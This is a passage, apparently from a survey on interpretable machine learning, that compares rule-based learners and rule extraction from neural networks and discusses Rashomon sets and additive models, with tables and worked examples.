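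$$F = \frac{(1+\alpha^2)\, A\, V}{\alpha^2 A + V},$$

where $A$ is close to 1 when the rule's predictions are accurate, $V$ is the share of the input space inside the box, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. At $\alpha = 0.05$, a value they recommend for many problems, a rule with $A = 0.9$ scores 0.88 if its box fills a tenth of the space and 0.74 if it fills a hundredth. Broad rules therefore beat narrow ones of equal accuracy, but size can't compensate for bad predictions.

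SupRB adds these rules to a pool. A genetic algorithm then chooses a subset of the pool, using a similar score that combines the subset's error with its number of rules. The two phases alternate 32 times and add four rules to the pool each time, so the algorithm selects the final model from 128 candidate rules.

Heider and colleagues compared SupRB with XCSF, single decision trees and random forests on four tasks: predicting power plant output, airfoil noise in a wind tunnel, concrete strength, and the energy needed to cool a building. The errors below are mean squared errors, scaled so that always predicting the average gives an error of about 1.

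| Task (inputs) | SupRB | XCSF after compaction | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant (4) | 3 rules, error 0.07 | 1,923 rules, error 0.06 | 556 leaves, error 0.06 | 194 trees, error 0.04 |
| Airfoil noise (5) | 33 rules, error 0.16 | 1,618 rules, error 0.12 | 68 leaves, error 0.27 | 228 trees, error 0.06 |
| Concrete (8) | 28 rules, error 0.14 | 482 rules, error 0.17 | 111 leaves, error 0.17 | 91 trees, error 0.09 |
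| Building cooling (8) | 12 rules, error 0.03 | 708 rules, error 0.02 | 27 leaves, error 0.08 | 122 trees, error 0.04 |

SupRB's error was within 0.04 of XCSF's on every task, and lower on concrete, with between 1/17 and 1/600 as many rules. In this comparison at least, XCSF's huge rule populations made it much harder to read and improved its accuracy very little.

SupRB compares less well with the forests. On building cooling, its 12 rules did as well as 122 trees, and on the power plant its three rules had an error 0.03 higher than the forest's. Both tasks are close to linear, so a few linear formulas describe them well. The single tree needed 556 leaves for the power plant because each leaf predicts one fixed number, and approximating a slope that way takes many small steps. On airfoil noise, which is strongly non-linear, SupRB used 33 rules and had a squared error of 0.16, compared with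 0.06 for the forest. XCSF also did worse than the forest, even with 1,618 rules, and its results on that task varied widely from run to run.

SupRB lost some accuracy on the airfoil task because it was set up to favor short rule sets. Heider and colleagues expect that it would make smaller errors if they relaxed that preference. Their experiment shows only one balance between accuracy and size for each task, and 33 rules may be a poor compromise.

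The number of rules also understates how much there is to read. One published rule, from a concrete model with 23 rules, gives a range for each of the eight inputs, such as 104.72 to 516.78 kg of cement per cubic metre, followed by eight weights and a constant. For one batch of concrete that it covers, the rule predicts a strength of 38.39 megapascals, against a measured 38.56. An engineer can learn something from the signs of the weights, for example that more water goes with weaker concrete in that region. But each rule contains 25 numbers, so all 23 contain 575, and SupRB blends the predictions of several rules where the regions they cover overlap.

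Results on datasets with more inputs suggest that SupRB's rule sets remain short, although their accuracy may not hold up. Shiraishi and colleagues collected SupRB's published results on two further datasets and ran XCSF on them without compaction. On a protein dataset with nine inputs, SupRB's 46 rules had an error of 0.63, better than the 0.74 of XCSF's 3,001 rules. On a Parkinson's disease dataset with 18 inputs, SupRB's 39 rules had an error of 0.31, against 0.09 for XCSF's 4,422. The figures come from separate experiments, so small differences mean little, but the threefold gap on the Parkinson's data is hard to dismiss. With 18 inputs, each SupRB rule can also contain 55 numbers, so a set of 39 can contain more than 2,000.

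### Crossing a frozen lake

For policies, the evidence on rule counts comes from much smaller problems. In *Pittsburgh Learning Classifier Systems for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Bishop, Gallagher and Browne (2022) compared XCS with their own system, PPL-ST, which evolves whole rule sets in the Pittsburgh style. They used FrozenLake, a grid world in which the program has to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and slippery ice sometimes sends a move sideways.

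In PPL-ST, each rule has learned estimates of the total reward that will follow its action and how much that reward varies. A rule's strength is the predicted reward minus the standard deviation, which favours actions with consistently high rewards. The system takes the action of the strongest matching rule. This is easier to follow than XCS's weighted average, though a reader still has to compute the strengths wherever rules disagree.

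On an 8×8 grid with a slip setting of 0.3, XCS's preferred moves came from an average of 272.2 rules, compared with 18.4 for PPL-ST, which also performed better there. The program has to move from 53 of the grid's cells; the rest are holes and the goal. A table listing the best move for each of those cells would have 53 lines. XCS used about five times as many rules as that, and PPL-ST used about a third as many.

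Bishop and colleagues had fixed the size of PPL-ST's rule sets at 21 in advance, so this compactness was not learned. They allowed 7 rules for the 4×4 grid and 42 for the 12×12 grid, which has 114 such cells. The experiment shows that evolution can find good policies of that length, given enough computation.

PPL-ST needs a lot of computation because it tests every candidate rule set from every starting cell, and it repeats each test many times since movement on the ice is random. On the 8×8 grid, which has 53 starting cells, each generation has 336 rule sets. PPL-ST runs each one for 10 episodes to adjust its rules and 1,590 more to measure its performance, which comes to 134.4 million episodes over 250 generations. For the slippery 12×12 grid, Bishop and colleagues report about 576 million episodes, which they describe as several orders of magnitude more than XCS used.

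PPL-ST's advantage also became less dependable on larger grids. Across 12 combinations of grid size and slipperiness, it beat XCS in six, tied in two and lost in four, and on the 12×12 grid it did not beat XCS at moderate slip settings. Its performance there was still rising when training ended, so even more computation might have helped. Bishop and colleagues add that each rule's condition needs one interval per observed quantity. A position on a grid needs only two, but a robot with 30 sensors would need 30 in every rule, and even a short list of such rules might be hard to read.

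### One input at a time

The 2026 paper by Shiraishi and colleagues attacks the $m^n$ problem directly. Their Kolmogorov-Arnold classifier system, KACS, relies on a theorem by the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. It states that any continuous function of $n$ inputs, each between 0 and 1, can be built from functions of a single input and addition:

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{j=1}^{2n+1} g_j\big(h_{j,1}(x_1) + h_{j,2}(x_2) + \dots + h_{j,n}(x_n)\big).$$

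KACS learns a separate small rule set for each inner function $h_{j,i}$ and each outer function $g_j$. Each rule has one interval and a straight-line formula, for example "if $x_3$ is between 0.2 and 0.4, output $0.1 + 0.7x_3$". With $m$ rules for each of the $2n^2 + 3n + 1$ functions, the total number of rules grows in proportion to $mn^2$. Ten inputs and five divisions require 1,155 rules, compared with 9.8 million if the rules used boxes. This comparison assumes that the one-input functions need no finer divisions than the original function did, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

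On five of eight test problems, KACS had significantly lower error on new data than XCSF, and on the other three there was no significant difference. KACS used 1,012 to 1,924 rules, while XCSF used 1,953 to 4,170. On a 20-input problem, KACS at first failed badly because its limit of 6,400 rules left only about seven for each function. With a limit of 19,680, it succeeded and ended with 4,017 rules and a lower error than XCSF, which used 15,690 rules.

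Shiraishi and colleagues write that a population of about 1,000 rules or more "should not be regarded as a directly human-readable rule list". They still see some benefit in the structure. Across six real datasets, each function had between 5 and 43 rules on average, and a person can plot any one of them as a curve.

The 153 curves for the concrete data are hard to interpret. A curve for cement shows how cement affects one of 17 intermediate totals, and each total passes through an outer curve that may reverse the effect. The totals have no names, so a reader has to work out what they mean, as with the strings on the message list in Holland's design. Although each KACS rule is about as simple as a rule can be, understanding one prediction means tracing values through all 153 curves.

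### Reading only the rules that matched

Defenders of large rule sets can reply that a reader needs to understand only the rules that match a given case, since only those rules influence the decision. On this view, people can read a population of 1,500 rules as they would a legal code, one clause at a time.

In the 2025 paper on β4-UCS, single rules are easy to read, but the rule sets are large. The system's average population size ranged from about 460 to 1,870 rules across 25 datasets. To illustrate the system's advantage over random forests and other opaque models, Shiraishi and colleagues print one rule from the wine dataset: if the alkalinity of the ash is between 28.35 and 28.66 and the nonflavanoid phenols are between 0.240 and 0.660, the wine belongs to class 1. The population containing that rule would typically have about 1,300 rules, for a dataset of 178 wines.

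The printed rule also can't fully explain any decision by itself, because β4-UCS classifies a wine by adding up votes from all the sufficiently experienced rules that match. Each vote is the product of the rule's fitness, the number of copies it stands for, and a degree of match between 0 and 1. The printed rule's vote might be the largest or one of many small ones, or the other rules might outvote it. A full local explanation therefore lists every matching rule and its weight, whereas in the first section's loan example one matching rule determined the decision.

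The number of rules a reader needs to explain one move depends on the system. The published figures for XCS on the 8×8 lake give a lower bound. Each of the 272.2 rules supports the preferred move in at least one of the 53 cells, so a cell has at least five such rules on average. To see why XCS preferred that move, a reader also needs the rules that predicted worse results for the other three moves. This is manageable for one move, but crossing the lake takes many moves.

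Reading only the rules that match a case, even when they are few, doesn't show how the system behaves overall. An auditor who suspects that a lender penalises people for moving house still has to go through the whole rule set. A computer can list every rule with a condition on house moves, but when rules vote, such a condition may never change an outcome, or may change it only in combination with others. The auditor then has to test the system from outside, much like a neural network. Small datasets can also produce large rule sets. The smallest rule set in the β4-UCS experiments had about 460 rules. It came from a dataset of 80 births with five facts about each, and its predictions on new cases were right 62% of the time.

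## Can readable rules be extracted from a trained neural network?

Rule extraction derives a set of rules or a decision tree that reproduces the behaviour of a trained neural network, whereas a classifier system learns rules directly. The technique dates from the late 1980s. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) identifies 81 distinct methods just for feedforward networks, in which information flows only from input to output.

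Rule extraction describes a network after training, so the network itself is not interpretable by construction. Extraction still belongs in this history because it seemed to offer a network's accuracy in a form people can read. If the rules were short and matched the network closely, a lender could use them instead of the network and lose almost no accuracy.

### Sorting and judging the methods

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle published the standard taxonomy of rule-extraction methods in 1995. It classifies methods by the form of their rules, how much of the network's internal structure they use, whether they need a special network or training procedure, the quality of their rules, and their computing time.

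Surveys mostly sort rule-extraction methods by how much they use the network's internals. A decompositional method derives rules for each unit (a weighted sum in the network) and then chains them together. A pedagogical method uses only the network's inputs and outputs. An eclectic method uses the weights but produces rules that map inputs directly to outputs.

The taxonomy has four criteria for rule quality. Accuracy is the share of new cases that the rules classify correctly, and fidelity is how often they agree with the network. Consistency means that retraining the network and extracting rules again produces rules that classify cases the same way. Comprehensibility is usually just a count of the rules and their conditions.

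### Reading rules off the weights

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, introduced a decompositional method that extracts rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold". Unusually, they built each network from rules in biology textbooks and papers, with a unit for each conclusion, and then trained it on examples to correct the rules. Most units therefore stood for a named concept before training. The method assumes that training roughly preserves these meanings and that each unit is always either almost fully on or almost fully off.

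Earlier methods searched each unit's incoming links for every combination that was enough to switch the unit on, and wrote a rule for each one. The number of combinations doubles with every extra link. Towell and Shavlik's method avoids this search:

1. For each unit, group the incoming links that have similar weights.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
3. Drop any group that makes no difference to whether the unit switches on.
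4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain each unit's threshold, which is the total it needs to switch on.
5. Write one rule per unit from the remaining weights and the threshold.
6. Where possible, replace the weights in the rule with simple counts.

In one example, a unit has four links with a weight of about 1.1 and three with a weight of about 6.1. Suppose its threshold is 11. The four weak links add at most 4.4, so with one strong link they reach only 10.5. Two strong links reach 12.2 by themselves. The weak links therefore never matter, and the rule is "at least 2 of the 3 strong inputs".

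The last step, removing the weights, can turn one rule into several. Another of their units switches on when 5.1 times the number of true conditions in a group of four, plus 3.5 times the number in a group of three, exceeds 10. Without the weights, this becomes three rules: the unit switches on if at least two of the four conditions are true, if at least one of the four and two of the three are true, or if all of the three are true.

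Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems about DNA. The first was to recognise promoters, the short sequences where a cell starts to read a gene. The 14 rules they had taken from the literature matched none of the 53 promoters in the data. The extracted rules were about as accurate as the trained network and significantly more accurate than the rules from every other method they tried. The second problem was to find splice junctions, where a cell cuts out superfluous DNA. On this problem, the extracted rules were no more accurate than the rules that C4.5, the tree learner, had learned directly from the data.

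The rule sets were small, with fewer rules than the original sets and about as many conditions. The search for combinations, by contrast, produced 322 rules for promoters and 364 for splice junctions. Towell and Shavlik admitted that their promoter rules were "somewhat murky", but the network they came from had about 3,000 links.

On the training examples, the rules agreed with the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice junctions. But on the few examples that the network got wrong, the rules made the same mistake only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions. Someone reading the rules to find the network's errors would therefore miss most of them.

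### Eleven of twenty

How short a rule set is depends on the language in which people write it. Take a unit with 20 equally weighted inputs that switches on when at least 11 of them are on. As an M-of-N rule, this takes one line. Ordinary if-then rules need a separate rule for every choice of 11 inputs, as with the majority vote in the previous section. The number of rules is

$$\binom{20}{11} = \frac{20!}{11!\,9!} = 167{,}960.$$

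At one rule per second, reading them all would take almost two days.

The majority vote among 11 bits, which took 924 if-then rules, needs only two M-of-N rules, one for each answer. Parity also needs fewer rules if the language allows "exactly M of N". Ten such rules cover every case in which an odd number of 20 bits are on, compared with 524,288 if-then rules.

But a more compact language has drawbacks. Suppose 14 of the 20 inputs are on and someone asks which of them caused the decision. Any 11 of the 14 would have been enough, and there are 364 ways to choose them, so the question has no short answer even though the rule fits on one line. M-of-N rules also suit only units whose weights fall into a few groups. If all 20 weights differ, averaging them misdescribes the unit, and keeping them separate makes the rule as complicated as the unit. Towell and Shavlik conceded that only an exact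 copy of a unit and its links would rule out such discrepancies.

### Rules that come with a proof

In many networks, no single unit stands for anything a person could name, so unit-by-unit rules are of little use. Sebastian Thrun's validity interval analysis instead proves statements about the network as a whole. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, considers rules that say "if every input lies within these limits, the answer is C". To test such a rule, the method assumes that it is false and looks for a contradiction:

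1. Restrict each input to the interval that the rule allows.
2. Restrict the output to values that mean "not C", and leave every other unit its full range.
3. Work forwards through the layers, calculating the smallest and largest value each unit can take, and narrow its interval accordingly.
4. Work backwards, narrowing the intervals of earlier units to fit those of later ones.
5. Repeat until the intervals stop changing or one of them is empty. If one is empty, no allowed input can lead to "not C", so the rule is true of the network.

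For example, suppose a single unit has two inputs between 0 and 1 and outputs C when $3x_1 + 2x_2 > 2$. The rule "if $x_1 \geq 0.8$, then C" passes the test because the total is at least 2.4 whatever $x_2$ is. The rule "if $x_1 \geq 0.6$, then C" fails because $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0$ give only 1.8. In networks with several layers, the method never proves a false rule, but it sometimes fails to prove a true one because it handles each layer separately.

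Thrun finds rules worth testing by starting from a single case, a box of zero size, and enlarging the box in small steps as long as the proof still works. El Mekkaoui and colleagues classify the method as eclectic.

Thrun applied rule extraction to a small network trained on data from a robot arm with five joints, mounted on a table. The network had learned from 8,192 examples to predict the position of the arm's tip from its joint angles. The rules had to separate safe positions from those that would drive the arm into the table. Some rules were quite general. Under one, which covered 17.1% of all positions, the arm is safe if the second joint is at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°, whatever the angles of the other joints.

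Coverage grew slowly as rules were added. The first 10 rules covered 30.2% of positions, the first 100 covered 47.8%, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and the first 10,000 covered 84.4%. Fidelity is perfect wherever a rule applies, but the rules become very narrow near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where an operator most needs guidance. Each rule covers a box with flat sides and the boundary is curved, so no finite number of rules can cover the space completely. Classifier systems with interval conditions have the same problem.

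The proofs also establish only that a rule matches the network. If the network wrongly predicts where the tip of the arm will be, a rule proven to match it can still send the arm into the table.

Thrun doubted that any technique would ever turn arbitrary networks into compact and accurate rules, and wrote that "Neural networks are their own best description". In his lecture notes *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, Włodzisław Duch describes the method's rules as numerous and too specific, and questions whether anyone has used the method much.

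### Growing a tree by querying the network

A pedagogical method does not need to look at the weights at all. Craven and Shavlik, in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, proposed treating extraction as a learning problem of its own, in which the network supplies the answers. Their best-known algorithm, TREPAN, grows a decision tree this way. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, describe these steps:

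1. Run the network on all the training cases and replace the true answers with the network's.
2. Choose the leaf where a further question could improve fidelity the most. The score of a leaf is the share of cases that reach it, multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
3. Invent additional cases that would reach this leaf, until there are at least 1,000 in total, and run the network on them.
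4. Find the best yes-or-no question for separating the cases, then try to improve it by extending it into an M-of-N question.
5. Stop splitting a leaf once the network almost certainly gives nearly all cases there the same answer. Stop growing the tree when it reaches a size limit, which was 15 questions in their experiments.

For example, a leaf that receives 30% of cases and disagrees with the network on 10% of them scores 0.03. A leaf that receives 10% of cases and disagrees on 40% of them scores 0.04, so TREPAN splits it first.

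When an ordinary learner grows a tree on 300 patients, only about 19 on average are left at each node after four questions, so it chooses the lower questions on very little evidence. TREPAN avoids this by generating as many extra cases as it needs. But it mostly draws each feature independently, so some of the invented patients have combinations of age, blood pressure and symptoms that no real patient has, and the tree has to fit the network's answers for them too.

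Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5 on four tasks. The networks were small, with one hidden layer of at most 40 units. The table gives averages over several runs.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree | TREPAN tree | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0%, 17.5 questions | 81.8%, 11.8 questions | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4%, 11.2 questions | 87.6%, 9.2 questions | 85.7% |
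| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3%, 155.0 questions | 91.4%, 10.0 questions | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2%, 20.1 questions | 90.8%, 11.2 questions | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were smaller and more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although on promoters the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Each TREPAN question can contain several conditions, but its tree for protein-coding DNA still has fewer conditions than C4.5's, with 36 across ten questions compared with 155. Another learner that used M-of-N questions but learned directly from the data was less accurate than TREPAN on all four tasks, so the richer questions do not explain the whole advantage.

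These results support Rudin's complaint that older algorithms make the tradeoff between readability and accuracy look steeper than it is. C4.5 did not find the smaller, more accurate trees that existed. On heart disease, its tree was 13.5 points less accurate than the network, while TREPAN's was only 2.7 points less accurate. But TREPAN's trees were still less accurate than the networks on every task, by 1.4 to 3.0 points.

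Training one model to imitate another is now called distillation, and researchers have since used it to obtain decision trees from reinforcement-learning agents.

### Should the rules copy the network's mistakes?

Researchers usually wanted extracted rules to have both high fidelity, meaning agreement with the network, and high accuracy. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, pointed out that these two goals can conflict. When the network gets a case wrong, a rule can match the network's answer or give the correct one, but not both. Rules with 100% fidelity can therefore be no more accurate than the network. Several researchers had found that their rules were more accurate than the network on new cases, and increasing the fidelity of those rules to 100% would have made them less accurate.

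TREPAN's results on promoters show that a tree could match its network more closely and yet be less accurate. Out of 1,000 new sequences, the network would get 94 wrong and the tree 124, and they would disagree on 143. Because there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The tree is therefore right on about 57 sequences that the network gets wrong, and wrong on about 86 that the network gets right. If the tree had copied the network's mistakes on those 57, its fidelity would have risen from 85.7% to about 91%, and its accuracy would have fallen from 87.6% to about 82%.

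There is no conflict on the other 86 sequences, since agreeing with the network would also have made the tree more accurate. Fidelity and accuracy conflict only where the network is wrong, so they conflict less often as networks improve.

Zhou's solution is to choose between fidelity and accuracy based on what the rules are for. If the goal is an accurate and readable model, the network is only a tool for producing it, and the rules don't have to match the network's predictions. If the goal is to understand the network, the rules should match all of its predictions, including the wrong ones. Rules that are more accurate than the network are then a bad sign, because they describe something else.

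Extraction produces a readable system only if the rules replace the network. If a lender discards the network and uses the extracted rules instead, anyone who reads them is reading the model that makes the decisions. If the lender keeps the network, the rules it shows to customers are only a post-hoc explanation, and Rudin's objections to such explanations apply.

### The difficulty of exact extraction

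According to Zhou, Mostefa Golea showed in 1996 that extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases. A method that was fast on every network would therefore also give fast solutions to a large family of difficult problems, including many in scheduling and logic. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

Always being able to extract exact rules from a neural network is at least as hard as checking whether a logical formula can be satisfied, which is a standard NP-hard problem. A small network can represent a formula made of several clauses that must all hold, such as "A or B" and "not A or C". It has one hidden unit for each clause and an output unit that switches on only when all the hidden units are on. An exact set of rules for when the output is on would be empty only if no input satisfies the formula, so extracting the rules would show whether the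 formula can be satisfied.

This result covers the worst case, and rules may be easier to extract from networks trained on real data. TREPAN avoids the difficulty by producing a small tree that is only approximately right. Zhou adds that learning rules directly from data is also NP-hard in many cases, so the result does not show that going through a network is harder. Faster computation would not shorten the list of rules either. A computer could list the 167,960 rules for the 11-of-20 unit in a moment, but a person would still have to read them.

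### Little use in practice

Three years after publishing TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik (1999) wrote in *Rule Extraction: Where Do We Go from Here?* that, after nearly a decade of active research, rule extraction had not made "as significant of an impact as it should have". They thought the need for it was greater than ever, and that it could still have such an impact if researchers turned to several commonly overlooked issues.

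In *Quo vadis?*, Diederich, Tickle and Geva reviewed two decades of work on rule extraction and found that data mining software generally did not include it. They blamed this partly on a lack of good evaluation techniques and large benchmark datasets. Two of the three had helped to write the 1995 taxonomy, so they were also judging their own field. El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that the number of papers on rule extraction fell after the 1990s and recovered only when interest in explaining deep networks grew.

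Rule-extraction methods remain hard to evaluate. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* compared five on eight measures and could not identify any as superior.

### Deep networks

El Mekkaoui and colleagues conclude that most of the 81 methods suit only shallow networks. DeepRED (2016) was an early attempt to extend the decompositional approach to networks with many layers. It fits decision trees that describe each layer's units in terms of the previous layer, then substitutes the resulting rules into one another until they depend only on the original inputs.

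Substitution can multiply the number of rules. Suppose a rule about the last hidden layer has three conditions, and each condition can be replaced by any of four rules about the previous layer, each with three conditions of its own. Substituting them gives $4^3 = 64$ rules with up to nine conditions each. Going back one more layer could turn each of these into $4^9 = 262{,}144$ rules. Many of them would be contradictory or redundant, and DeepRED prunes unimportant inputs to limit the growth, but its running time still grows exponentially with depth. A later method, REM-D, merges rules as it goes instead of at the end. Another, ECLAIRE, is designed to avoid the exponential growth.

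Bologna, Boutay and colleagues (2025), in *Fidex and FidexGlo*, extracted rules from convolutional networks, the standard type for recognising images. They noted that fitting a decision tree to a deep network, as TREPAN does with a shallow one, generally gives poor accuracy and fidelity. Their method adds a fixed layer at the front of the network that rounds every pixel's brightness to one of a limited number of levels. The network's answer can then change only at known brightness values, which serve as the possible conditions for rules. To explain one image, the method repeatedly adds the condition that most improves the rule's agreement with the network, for at most 20 steps. It does this for every training image, sorts the rules by how many images they cover, and keeps rules from the top until they cover every training image.

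On ordinary tabular data, the rule sets are short. The method needed about 14 rules to describe a group of 25 small networks trained on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, for which XCS produced over 2,000 rules. The rules had a fidelity of 99.4% and matched the networks' accuracy of 97.3%. Images gave very different results. The networks below are based on VGG, a 16-layer design.

| Task | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Rules | Conditions per rule |
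|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.5% | 96.1% | 96.4% | 6,064 | 5.6 |
| Happy or unhappy faces | 90.8% | 86.2% | 93.1% | 6,765 | 4.4 |
| Cracks in buildings | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 1,104 | 14.2 |

On handwritten digits, the rules made about seven times as many errors as the network, even though their fidelities look high. On faces, always answering "unhappy" would be right 75% of the time, and the rules lost almost a third of the network's improvement over that baseline. The face rules were also very specific, with about one for every four training faces. Bologna and colleagues report that extraction took thirteen hours on 128 processors in one example, and they acknowledge that examining thousands of rules takes time.

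The rules also depend on the network to settle conflicts. When rules for different answers match the same image, the method keeps those that agree with the network and discards the others. Someone who had only the rules could not do this, so the fidelity figures may be too high.

A few rules did reveal something about how the networks work. One rule for cracks covered 4,549 training images, and its conditions describe a dark spot near the middle of a bright picture. A network that relies on this might also classify a stain as a crack. But most rules for faces cover few images, and a condition such as "this pixel is brighter than a certain value" has no meaning until someone marks the pixel on a face and sees that it falls on the teeth. Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, have since developed rules based on small patches of the image.

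### Networks that read sequences

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal state, which is a list of numbers. Since the early 1990s, researchers have described such networks with finite automata instead of rules. An automaton has a limited number of states, and each state has an arrow for each symbol that leads to the next state. Parity needs a separate if-then rule for every possible input, but an automaton with two states, "odd so far" and "even so far", can compute it for sequences of any length.

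In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) used a classic algorithm that learns an automaton from the answers to two types of question. The first is whether a given sequence belongs to the language, which they answered by running the network. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, on which sequence it fails. They could not answer this directly from the network, so they compared the automaton with a rough map of the network's internal states. When the two disagreed about a sequence, either the automaton was wrong and the sequence was a counterexample, or the map was too coarse and needed refining.

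The method recovered correct automata with a handful of states for simple artificial languages. Its search for counterexamples also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. For example, it found short strings misclassified by a network that had learned to recognise simple email addresses and had made no mistakes on its training or test data. However, no finite automaton can check whether brackets match at every depth of nesting, so describing a network that had learned this perfectly would take an ever larger automaton as the nesting grew deeper.

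Language models use a different design, the transformer, which uses a mechanism called attention to draw on all the earlier words. Nobody has reduced a whole language model to a readable set of rules, but recent work has tried to describe parts of one. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights. They started from features, recurring patterns that another program had found in the output of the model's attention layers, and looked for rules describing which words activate each one. In a typical rule, a Canadian city earlier in the text, followed by "speaks", makes "English" more likely. Other rules describe exceptions; for example, the word "Montreal" cancels this effect.

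About 100 rules of the first type were enough to describe most features well. Exceptions were also common, appearing in over a quarter of the features even in the first layer. People usually interpret a feature by looking at texts that activate it, so they can easily miss exceptions that the rules can reveal. But at 100 rules per feature, describing 10,000 features would take a million rules, which would still cover only what the attention layers do.

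## On which kinds of data do simple models match complex ones?

About 14 rules were enough to describe networks trained on breast cancer measurements, while a network trained on handwritten digits took more than 6,000. Because much depends on the data, Rudin denies the tradeoff only for tables in which each column means something by itself and the columns cannot fully predict the outcome.

### One loan dataset, many good models

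In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released 23 facts about each of a set of loan applicants for a competition in explaining black-box predictions of default. The organisers assumed that no readable model could be accurate enough. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of model on these data. Boosted trees, which add up many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, were 72.3% accurate, and an eight-layer neural network was 72.2% accurate. A random forest reached 69.7%, and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, reached 73.1%. The best result, 73.8%, came from a readable model that combines scores from several smaller models. Accuracy varied by about two points between test samples, so most of these differences mean little. A single tree with seven leaves also got about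 72% right, and took eight seconds to find.

The models reached similar accuracy in different ways. Scrambling one column, an external estimate of the applicant's risk, raised the boosted trees' error measure by 18% but the best readable model's by only 1%. Reading one good model therefore shows how that model decides, but not which facts about applicants lead to default.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models $\mathcal{F}$ as all the models whose error on the training data, $\hat L(f)$, is within a margin $\theta$ of the lowest in the class:

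$$\{f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat L(f) \le \hat L(\hat f) + \theta\}.$$

If the best loan model gets 27% of cases wrong and $\theta$ is one percentage point, every model with an error of 28% or less belongs to the Rashomon set. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of models in the class that belong to this set.

### Why one of them should be simple

Suppose, as Semenova and her co-authors do to build intuition, that the simple models lie scattered at random among the complex ones. If a fraction $r$ of all the models are good, the chance that at least one of $n$ simple models is good is roughly

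$$1 - (1-r)^n.$$

If $r$ is 1%, 526 simple models give a chance of over 99%. If $r$ is 0.1%, 526 models give a chance of only about 41%, and raising it above 99% takes about 5,000.

Real simple models aren't distributed randomly among complex ones, so the full argument needs two other conditions. Every complex model must have a simple one within some fixed distance, measured by how much their outputs differ, and a small change in outputs must change the error only slightly. If the Rashomon set then contains every model within that distance of some complex model, it also contains a simple one. A large set helps because the simple model can be a fairly rough approximation and still count as good. Small trees often approximate larger trees well enough, but they approximate parity very poorly because it depends on every bit, so the argument fails there.

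Analysts can't check the premise directly, because the relevant set consists of models with low error on all possible new cases and they have only a sample. Semenova and colleagues suggest an indirect sign. If very different algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset, its Rashomon set is probably large, and a search for a simple model is likely to succeed. The FICO data showed this sign clearly. Checking for it is easier than optimising a small tree, since it only requires running several standard algorithms.

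### What noise contributes

In Rudin's account, noise leads analysts to choose a simpler class of models because complex ones overfit, meaning that they fit the noise in the training data. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* why noise causes overfitting. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so error on the training data becomes a worse guide to error on new cases.

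People switch to a simpler model class in response to limited data. Noise hides the finer patterns in the data but doesn't simplify the process behind them. With ten million loans instead of ten thousand, some of those patterns would stand out, and a complex model could use them. The advantage of simple models should therefore shrink as datasets grow.

Rudin and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which a complicated function determines every label without noise. Very few models may then fit well, and none of them need be simple. Rule extraction is such a problem, because the labels to reproduce are the outputs of a fixed network. This helps explain why extracted rules had to become so numerous to match their networks closely, even though a readable model trained on the original noisy labels might have done as well as the network. But data without noise don't always favour complex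 models. Almost any method classifies the standard collection of handwritten digits well, for example, because the classes lie far apart.

### How an additive model works

Rudin's idea of a simple model is wider than a straight-line formula. It includes the generalized additive model, which gives each column its own curve and adds up the results:

$$s = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p).$$

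Here $\beta_0$ is a starting score and $f_1$ is the curve for the first column. In a linear model, every curve must be a straight line. Rudin gives age as an example of why this is too strict. The risk that a person reoffends falls with age and then levels off, which a straight line cannot show.

To score a loan applicant, a reader finds the applicant's value on the horizontal axis of each plot, reads off the height of the curve, and adds the heights to a starting score. Suppose the starting score is −2, and her late payments add 0.9, her long credit history subtracts 0.4, and her debts add 0.6. The total is −0.9, which the standard conversion $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns into a 29% chance of default. The plots are the model itself, so reading them loses no information. Every curve in an additive model feeds directly into the score, whereas the 153 curves of the Kolmogorov-Arnold classifier system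 fed into unnamed totals.

*Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012) attributes the readability of these models to their lack of interactions. The curve for late payments has the same shape for every applicant, regardless of age or debts, so a person can study one plot at a time. One such model for the FICO data uses 11 of the 23 columns and is 72.3% accurate. This is about as accurate as the seven-leaf tree, which predicts entirely from combinations of conditions.

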